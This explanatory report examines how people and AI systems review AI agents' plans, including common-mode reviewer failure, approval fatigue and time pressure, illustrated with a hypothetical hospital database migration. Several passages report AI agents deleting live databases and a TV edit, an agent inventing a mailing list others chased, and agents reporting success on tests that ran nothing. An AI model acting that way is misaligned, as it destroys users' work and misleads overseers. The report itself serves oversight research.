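# Independent review of AI-generated plans: what lets reviewers stop a bad plan, and when separate evaluators fail together

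## What reviewing an AI plan involves, and how reviewers can fail together

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a database, to work through a task in many steps. Before acting, many agents write a plan describing the steps they propose to take, which they submit for approval before or during execution. The planner is the AI system that writes the plan, and a reviewer is a person or another AI system that judges it. Software developers already review such plans every day, and most of the direct evidence comes from them, but the problem of judging a plan arises wherever an agent can alter something people depend on.

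*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how developers review plans in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. When a developer asks for a feature, the agent reads the related files, traces how data flows between parts of the program, and drafts a plan that lists which files it will change and how. It changes no code until the developer accepts the plan. The plan has to give the agent every command and file name it needs to do the work, and also show the engineer who checks it the few choices that matter. A good plan doesn't guarantee good work. One of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

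Review can happen at several points besides approval before execution. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents at four points: setting rules before the agent gets a task, working on the plan with it, watching it run, and inspecting the result. Review can also happen at a checkpoint partway through. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a checkpoint where the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly.

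The errors a reviewer can catch depend on the stage at which they review the plan. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, and a request for approval that arrives after an irreversible action only notifies the reviewer, who can no longer stop it. People also cannot approve every action in a long task, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

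At any point before a plan is carried out, the reviewer can accept it, change it (by editing it or sending it back with comments), or stop it. Reviewers usually accept. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a deployed system whose engineers approved 82% of its coding plans. That figure alone doesn't show whether the review works, because it could result from either good plans or inattentive engineers.

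### Misses and false rejections

A reviewer can be wrong in two ways, by accepting a flawed plan (a miss) or by rejecting or sending back a sound one (a false rejection).

Reducing misses (flawed plans approved) tends to increase false rejections (sound plans stopped), and vice versa, because a reviewer rarely knows that a plan is flawed and must decide how much suspicion justifies an objection. Suppose 20 of 100 plans contain a serious flaw. A reviewer who objects only when strongly suspicious might miss 10 flawed plans and reject 4 sound ones. If the same reviewer objects at mild suspicion, the count might become 3 misses and 24 false rejections. Changing the threshold doesn't improve the reviewer's judgement, so reducing both errors requires a better way to tell flawed plans from sound ones, such as more information or a test.

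Rejecting a sound plan can lead to harmful changes as well as delay. *PIVOT* (2026) examined an AI critic inside a system called SE-Agent on travel-planning tasks. With stronger underlying models, the critic's precision (the share of its objections that identified a real flaw) fell from 0.99 to 0.49. With Claude 4.6 Opus, it made 95 unnecessary corrections, 40 of which made the result worse.

Part of that fall may come from better planners producing fewer flawed plans. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If half of 100 plans are flawed, it makes 40 correct objections and 5 wrong ones. If the planner improves until only 10 are flawed, the same critic makes 8 correct objections and 9 wrong ones. So a reviewer that helped with an older planner may do harm with a better one, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

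### A hospital moves its appointment records

Suppose a hospital's IT department asks an AI agent to move the hospital's appointment records from an old database to a new one. The agent plans to close the booking system on Saturday night, copy the records across, compare the number of records in each database, connect the booking software to the new database, and delete the old one. If anything goes wrong, staff will restore the latest nightly backup.

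The fallback comes from the runbook, the department's operating manual for its databases. A two-year-old line in it describes the nightly backups as complete and tested. That was true then, but the department has since changed its storage software, and nobody can restore the files the backup job now writes. The job still ends each night with a success message because it checks only that a file exists.

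The planner bases the fallback on one line in the runbook. An AI reviewer compares the plan with the runbook and finds no conflict. A database administrator who joined the hospital last year finds the same line and approves the plan. Neither reviewer was lazy, and nor was the planner, but all three relied on the same outdated line for the one point that could lose the hospital its appointments.

Backups sometimes fail when they are needed. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume and that one command could wipe both without confirmation. The cloud provider later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In October, an AI agent reportedly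 deleted the edit of a Swedish television show. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to cut a whole season again from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) also found experimental evidence that agents act on stale documents. They took three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects and had two models fix 22 bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. Agents ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds. They never went to an outdated code location, because the tasks did not require it. Whether agents relied on a stale line depended on whether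 the task required using it, and the hospital's fallback does require using the stale information.

The stale test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the system often reported success. In 19 of one model's 40 runs, the first check of the repair tested nothing. No agent corrected the instruction file, but the agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run because a missing folder soon becomes obvious, unlike a broken backup, which can go unnoticed until someone tries to restore it.

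### Common-mode failure and where it comes from

Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Electropedia's international vocabulary of electrical engineering defines it as two or more systems or components failing in the same way because of one event or cause (*common mode failure*, 2014). In plan review, the components are safeguards that fail on the same case for a shared reason.

Nuclear engineers have counted failures with a shared cause for decades, because a reactor's safety depends on its spare pumps and generators not all stopping together. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report 2,197 events in which a shared cause impaired two or more components. In 173 of them, every redundant component failed at once. Human actions in design or operation were the main causes of these complete failures, and manufacturing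 defects caused far fewer. Only ten of the events involved digital control equipment, but five of those were complete failures. With so few events, this is at most a hint that software is more likely than pumps to fail completely when a shared cause affects it.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses one flawed plan in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same flawed plan one time in a hundred. If every miss comes from the same bad document, both miss it one time in ten, and the second reviewer adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety techniques in general, arguing that combining several imperfect protections works only to the extent that they don't fail together.

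Reviewers can share five things that lead them to the same error. The hospital's plan could slip through by way of any of them.

| Source of shared error | How the hospital's flaw gets through |
|---|---|
| Shared model | The planner and the AI reviewer run on the same language model, which tends to treat a finished backup as a working one. |
| Shared training data | Two different models learned from the same manuals and forum posts, where "take a backup" is the end of the matter. |
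| Shared context | Both AI systems and the administrator read the same outdated runbook. |
| Shared specification | The written request for the job asks for a backup and never mentions a trial restore, so the plan meets it. |
| Shared incentives | The project manager wants the move finished by Saturday, and the administrator reports to the project manager. |

A shared model is the most obvious of these. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model builds, defends and tests a piece of software, a flaw in its blind spot will be introduced during building, missed by the defence and never tested for. Shared training data may limit how much it helps to use a reviewer from another company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how often two models agree on a wrong verdict, using simple classifiers to read the verdicts. With one type of classifier,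 the rate was 9.8% within a model family and 8.9% across families. With the other, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair seems to matter more than whether the two models come from the same family.

Switching to a new model does not change the context that reviewers share. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a common feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, and neither majority voting nor a judge with access to the original material brought acceptance below half. Shared tools can cause the same problem. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that a common tool interface can compromise components that look separate. If both of the hospital's AI systems check the backups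 through one dashboard, they are relying on the same source.

One odd case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share chat and files. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list while the agents were organising an event. Claude Sonnet was told to look up the list and created an empty file with its name. Four agents took the file as evidence that the list existed and searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) concludes that using a mix of models can limit this kind of cascading error but not prevent it.

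A specification, unlike context, defines what counts as correct. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a game project whose combat specification still referred to data fields that the developers had replaced. An agent following it built the damage calculations on the old fields, and a reviewer who checked that code against the specification would have found no errors.

Agreement among reviewers cannot reveal any of these sources. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows why for reviewers who give scores. Each reviewer *i* gives a score *s<sub>i</sub>* = *q* + *B* + *b<sub>i</sub>* + *e<sub>i</sub>*, where *q* is the plan's true quality, *B* is a bias the whole panel shares, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the reviewer's own bias and *e<sub>i</sub>* is noise. Subtracting one reviewer's score from another's removes both *q* and *B*. Comparing reviewers can therefore show which ones are harsher than others, but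 not whether they are all too lenient, however many join the panel.

Evidence from outside the panel can help keep reviewers from all making the same mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) gave panels of three AI judges factual claims that contained a wrong number. All three judges accepted the false claim in 15.9% of cases without reference material, and in none with trusted references. This was a best case, because the references directly contradicted the claims. Checking the actual system can also help. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose earlier experience of a service was out of date. Instructing them to read back what the service had stored raised their success rate from 46% to 91%, provided the documentation was complete. In the hospital example, the equivalent is to restore last night's backup onto a spare machine and check the result.

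### Independence, and a proposal that depends on it

Shared incentives have received the most careful treatment from safety regulators. For the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), to challenge is "to question and require explanation and/or justification" for a decision that could affect nuclear safety. Independence, in ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), is freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. A person can demonstrate it by having no direct line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the idea or decision. Independent challenge, then, is the questioning of a decision by someone who had no part in making it and no stake in its going ahead. (ONR also expects the challengers to have standing and a route to the top of the organisation.)

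The hospital's administrator fails this test because the administrator reports to the project manager. But an outsider who passed it could still read the runbook and believe it. ONR's conditions cover motive and authorship but not shared context. Other parts of the guide partly address shared context by calling for challenge that is diverse enough to cater for different kinds of failure, and for boards to have independent sources of information.

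In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues for building AI systems around this separation rather than handing consequential tasks to a single agent that plans and acts by itself. In his design, diverse models propose plans, and separate, diverse evaluators help people choose among them. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under independent monitoring that can send it back for revision. Drexler adds that the design describes only roles, so one large model could in principle fill them all. The hospital already has many of these roles, with a planner, two evaluators and a fallback, but separate roles do not by themselves provide the diversity and independence that Drexler asks for. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied chains of planner, executor and critic, and describes errors that pass unnoticed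 from one stage to the next.

After its near miss, the hospital could improve the administrator's review, or it could add reviewers and split the work among more modules (parts of the system that each do one job). Which option is worth paying for depends on what enables a single reviewer to find a flaw and act on it, and on when additional reviewers or modules catch something the first would have missed.

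## Giving human reviewers the information they need

Reviewers can only catch problems that are detectable from the material they have. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped the hospital's database administrator, because neither the plan nor the runbook showed that nobody could restore the nightly backups.

To find a flaw in a plan, a human reviewer needs five things: the goal and its constraints, the plan's assumptions, evidence that does not come from the planner, the alternatives the planner rejected, and a clear view of which steps are irreversible. (AI reviewers need a somewhat different set, which a later section covers.) Here is the list for the hospital.

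| What the reviewer needs | In the hospital's plan | What the administrator should have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and constraints | "Move the appointment records to the new database" | The original request, with the condition behind it: no appointment may be lost |
| Assumptions | None listed | Staff can restore the nightly backup; equal record counts mean identical records |
| Evidence from outside the planner | A line from the runbook | The result of restoring last night's backup onto a spare machine |
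| Rejected alternatives | None listed | Keep the old database, closed to changes, for a month before deleting it |
| Steps that nobody can undo | Deletion, as the last of five ordinary-looking steps | Deletion marked as permanent, next to the fallback it depends on |

The best place for a reviewer to start is the step that can't be undone, the deletion of the old database. Until the agent deletes it, staff can reconnect the booking software to it and carry on. Afterwards, recovery depends on the backup, and therefore on one old line in the runbook. A reviewer who works backwards from the deletion reaches this weak point in a few questions, instead of first reading through five sensible steps.

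Rejected alternatives also help reviewers question a bad plan without finding its flaw. If the hospital kept the old database for a month, a broken backup would no longer threaten the appointments on Saturday night. The administrator wouldn't need to discover that the backup was broken, and would only have to ask why the plan deletes a database that costs so little to keep.

Agents rarely present their work in this form. Most show a trace, a running record of the planned steps, the actions taken and the reasons for them, often with screenshots.

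### Small errors in long records

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such traces, with 12 participants in each. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse actions that it cannot reverse.

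In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

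Most of the errors in the aquarium task were hidden assumptions. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

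The failed pizza order shows why reviewers need evidence from a source other than the planner. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. People sometimes saw a warning sign and carried on anyway. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was taking its aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

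A participant could spot an error and still fail to correct it, as happened with the youth price, so these counts don't measure how often participants missed errors. They do show that being able to inspect and interrupt an agent at every stage is of limited use to someone who doesn't know where to look. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several checked them only when the final answer seemed odd.

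### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

When the full record is too long to read, a good explanation of it could help reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation in their second study. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at tasks the agent had already finished and judged whether its answer was correct.

The Flowchart display showed the agent's main actions as boxes and arrows. The Citation display gave a short written account of the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots. The Specification display showed the least about the process. It listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

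| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Others were reassured to see evidence on the screen, though some hadn't opened all the screenshots. The display that emphasized the process most was also the worst at exposing wrong answers.

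That ranking is weak evidence, because each display came with its own three tasks and the Flowchart's may have been harder. But the reason people gave is worth taking seriously, because an agent can visit the right website, follow the right steps and still copy the wrong number. A plan can go wrong in the same way. Most administrators would put the hospital's five steps in the same order. The flaw is that one step relies on a false fact, and a summary of the steps leaves out the facts they rely on.

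For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of the three displays into one. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the tasks had wrong answers.

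They report the results as Hedges' *g*, a measure of how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between individual results:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>) / *s*

Here *M*<sub>new</sub> and *M*<sub>old</sub> are the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation (the typical distance of a single result from its average), and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. For example, people who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one, with a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by 61.7 gives −0.67, which the correction changes to *g* = −0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new display. By convention 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

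Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 with the old display. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict than with the old display (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale, *g* = 0.85).

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy, two more correct judgements with the new display, came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. The new display also made people surer of their judgement when they missed a wrong answer. That could matter a good deal in practice, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again or ask a colleague.

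A study of 12 people can't establish much, however. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display might make reviewers noticeably less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for the time saved on correctly recognised errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so there may be no saving. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it does so barely, running from 0.01 to 1.88. Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 22 misses as independent when some of the 12 participants must have made more than one.

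Explanations can still be useful. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and in the second study some of them used it to find errors. But a list of assumptions can also make a result look more credible. One participant in the third study accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, although that didn't show that the assumptions were true.

### Asking reviewers what the plan takes for granted

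One way to get people to test an assumption is to make them stop and name it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI-generated plans, using cognitive forcing functions, which are interruptions that make a person think something through before going on. They recruited 214 people online and gave each five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising council meeting minutes. Every task came with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

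Three of the five plans contained a seeded flaw, an error the researchers had added on purpose. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. The draft always had the same flaw as the plan. Participants gave a first opinion of the plan and draft, went through one of four conditions, and then gave a final opinion with written comments.

| Condition | What the participant did | People | Wrong judgements, adjusted |
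|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clicked a button to proceed | 60 | 52% |
| Assumptions | Picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it | 45 | 33% |
| WhatIf | Picked the most critical step and considered what would follow if it failed or changed | 50 | 58% |
| Both | Answered the Assumptions question, then the WhatIf questions | 59 | 42% |

The last column covers all five tasks, so it counts false rejections as well as misses. It also adjusts for the task and for differences between participants. Ghosh and colleagues label these figures as accuracy, but their main results rank the conditions in the opposite order, with Assumptions the most accurate and WhatIf the least. The figures therefore only make sense as rates of wrong judgements.

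Overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output, was also lowest with Assumptions and highest with WhatIf. That difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008), and its reported effect size corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. No other pair of conditions differed significantly, including Assumptions and None. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking what-if questions, but much weaker evidence that it is better than asking nothing.

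The adjusted analysis is inconclusive. In one estimate, the odds of a wrong judgement with Assumptions are less than half of those with None (*p* = 0.002), but a stricter comparison of the same two groups finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.33).

Ghosh and colleagues think it is better to ask reviewers about a plan's assumptions than to ask what-if questions, because the assumptions are already in the steps. A reviewer can look at a step, see what it takes for granted and compare that with the task. A what-if question asks the reviewer to imagine a change and follow its consequences through the rest of the plan, which is harder and may lead away from the actual flaw. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking. The question about assumptions led this person back to a particular step, where the AI had assumed access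 to information that the source material didn't contain.

The benefit in the Assumptions condition may have come from the information people received rather than the type of thinking, and the experiment cannot rule this out. Participants in that condition could choose from possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for every step of each plan. The what-if questions came from a fixed template, so people in the WhatIf condition had to come up with specific information about the plan themselves.

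Either way, it seems sensible to show reviewers the specific assumptions behind a plan, but a list written by the planner may leave some out. The hospital's planner could have omitted the backup from its list because nothing it had read cast doubt on the backup. Reviewers should therefore ask "what has to be true for this step to be safe?" before they read the planner's list, or at least look for assumptions the list doesn't include.

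Participants overrated the combination of the two questions, Both, which they found more helpful than either question alone although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues also write that participants found WhatIf more helpful even though it worked less well, but participants did not rate it significantly above Assumptions. In the interviews, six people preferred Assumptions and four preferred WhatIf.

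Effort may be the reason. Participants found Both more mentally demanding than Assumptions. Interviewees said that the what-if questions made them think "more in depth", and one called them "more mental work than I expected". Hard thinking can feel like thorough checking, even when it is directed at the wrong part of the plan. Anyone choosing between review forms would learn more from planting a few flaws in a plan and counting how many the reviewers find than from asking them which form they prefer.

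### Letting reviewers edit the plan

A reviewer could help write a plan instead of answering questions about it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this improves people's trust and the results. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a television repair. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

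The experiment had four groups because it separately varied participants' control over planning and execution. Before the agent began, some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan, and others could not change it. During execution, some participants approved or corrected each action, and others let the agent run. Three of the six initial plans were correct and three had flaws.

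He and colleagues studied whether people's trust was calibrated, meaning that they trusted correct plans and results and distrusted flawed ones. Involving people did not improve calibration at either stage. The researchers suggest this was probably because plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Participants who were more involved also reported a higher mental load and less confidence in their decisions.

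Correcting the agent during execution made the task more likely to end correctly. Editing the plan could repair a flawed one, but on some tasks it made the plan worse. As with the AI critic in *PIVOT*, the harm from editing should matter more as planners improve.

This pattern makes sense given what a person learns at each stage. Editing lets a reviewer change a plan but gives them no new information about which part of it is wrong. The hospital's administrator, for example, would have learned nothing about the backups by editing the plan. During execution, the agent proposes a specific action, with an amount and an account number that the person can compare with the request.

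The study can't separate the effect of a plan's quality from the effect of the task's risk, because the three flawed plans were for the tasks people had rated riskiest and the three correct plans were for the least risky. People may treat a credit card payment differently from an alarm clock regardless of the plan's quality.

### Comparing the agent's work with something else

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a clearer improvement. Its tool, Trace2Flow, turns the trace of a finished task into a workflow, a diagram with a box for each step and lines showing where each step's data went. Users can open a box to see the step's input and output, and they can rerun a single step. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. In some sessions they had only the chat, which showed the agent's progress and final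 output, and in others they also had the workflow.

Participants judged the task correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone and in 15 of 23 with the workflow. The results for individual tasks explain much of the apparent conflict with the Magentic-UI study, where the Flowchart performed poorly.

| Error in the finished task | Correct with chat | Correct with workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
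| The non-fiction books never went to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

A diagram helps reviewers spot an error that changes how the diagram looks, such as by crossing lines or leaving out a branch. One participant who found the missing sheet said, "There should be a third branch." But a fictional town looks the same as a real one in a diagram, so someone has to know, or look up, that it doesn't exist. The hospital's broken backup would be hard to spot for the same reason, because a workflow diagram of the plan would show a line from the deletion to the backup but not whether the backup works.

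How participants used the material seems to have mattered even more than which display they had. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the workflow were right in neither of 2. Those who looked at both separately were right in 4 of 8, and those who compared one source with another, such as the prompt with the output, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own approach, so some of the difference may reflect how careful they were.

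Without such a comparison, people tended to check that the output existed, not that it was right. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and concluded that the screening had worked. The hospital's plan includes a similar check, which compares the number of records in the two databases. This would reveal a missing appointment but not one copied with the wrong date.

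Two of the four errors were in the prompt, not in the agent's work. The prompt about news articles mixed up the two destinations, and the agent followed it. A reviewer who compared the result with the prompt would have found that they matched. Participants had a chance of catching the error only because Wu and colleagues had also described the situation behind the task to them. This is a reason to show reviewers the original goal as well as the instructions derived from it.

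Every finished task in Wu and colleagues' study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the workflow also leads people to reject sound work.

Their participants, like those in the Magentic-UI studies, were judging finished work. They could open the spreadsheet or look in the shopping cart. Someone reviewing a plan has no result to inspect yet, so somebody has to produce the outside evidence beforehand. The hospital could require every plan with a permanent step to come to the reviewer with a recent test of its fallback, run by someone other than the planner. The administrator would then have received the error message from a failed restore along with the plan, and could have seen the problem without suspecting it first. This rule would also leave the reviewer less to check, which helps because attention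 is limited.

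## Giving human reviewers enough time and attention

Suppose the hospital's IT department comes to rely on AI agents that submit 120 plans a day. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing them all takes 24 hours. A person can do perhaps six productive hours of reviewing a day, so the department needs four reviewers. If it has only one, that person has 3 minutes per plan.

A lone reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each plan will finish 30 of the day's 120 plans, leaving 90 waiting by the first evening and 180 by the second. Dividing the time unequally is a better option. If 12 of the day's plans contain an irreversible step, spending the full 12 minutes on each of those takes 144 of the day's 360 minutes and leaves 216 for the other 108 plans, or 2 minutes each.

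| Arrangement | Minutes per plan with an irreversible step | Minutes per other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers | 12 | 12 |
| One reviewer, equal time | 3 | 3 |
| One reviewer, time by risk | 12 | 2 |

Each dangerous plan gets nine more minutes of review, and each ordinary plan gets one minute less. Two minutes is still very little. A reviewer reading at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would need all of it to read 480 words, with no time left to think about them.

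A manager can't work out how many reviewers to hire from the agents' accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 120 plans a day, that would be about 47 reviews for the first system and 36 for the second, a difference of more than two hours of review time.

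### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests gradually stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Most commands are harmless, so 97% could be roughly the right approval rate.

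To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only 6 that it let through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

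Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files. But even if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed more than half. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain evidence of fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than one person through a long session.

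Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, without which they could face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

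A long run of approvals is poor evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that the approvals may equally reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more encouraging, since it suggests that people engage with requests that have some substance and don't come constantly. But it doesn't show that they find the flaws, because a developer may reject a plan after changing their mind about a feature. A reviewer with 120 plans a day may also come to treat them the way developers treat permission prompts.

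### Reviewing against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how time pressure affects people who receive AI advice. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

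In the larger experiment, with 316 people, some participants had 20 minutes with no visible clock. Others saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance meant giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Overreliance, no timers → timers | Accuracy, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers → timers |
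|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| After the person's first answer | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
| Never | – | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (*p* = 0.008) but lowered accuracy by only 3, probably because hurried people also followed the AI more often when it was right. A rushed plan reviewer could likewise have a good overall record, because most plans are sound, while missing many more of the few bad ones.

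An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance (51% to 56%, *p* = 0.13). Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had worked with a timer kept about the same pace after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, the pace they adopt in a busy month could continue into a quiet one.

Other results on time pressure are mixed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people who assessed tissue images moved slightly closer to the AI's advice under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Their confidence hardly changed. Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice, and having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

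One explanation for most of these findings is that people in a hurry stay with whichever answer came first. That would be a problem for plan review, because the planner's answer nearly always comes first.

### Why people miss rare flaws

As planners improve, serious flaws become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists study this by having people search for a target that most images don't contain, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

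This could happen because people get worse at telling targets from other objects, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift towards answering "absent" (*g* = −1.80), but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects (*g* = 0.13). Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. In plan review, this would mean that reviewers miss more bad plans and wrongly reject fewer good ones, even though they can still tell the two apart as well as before.

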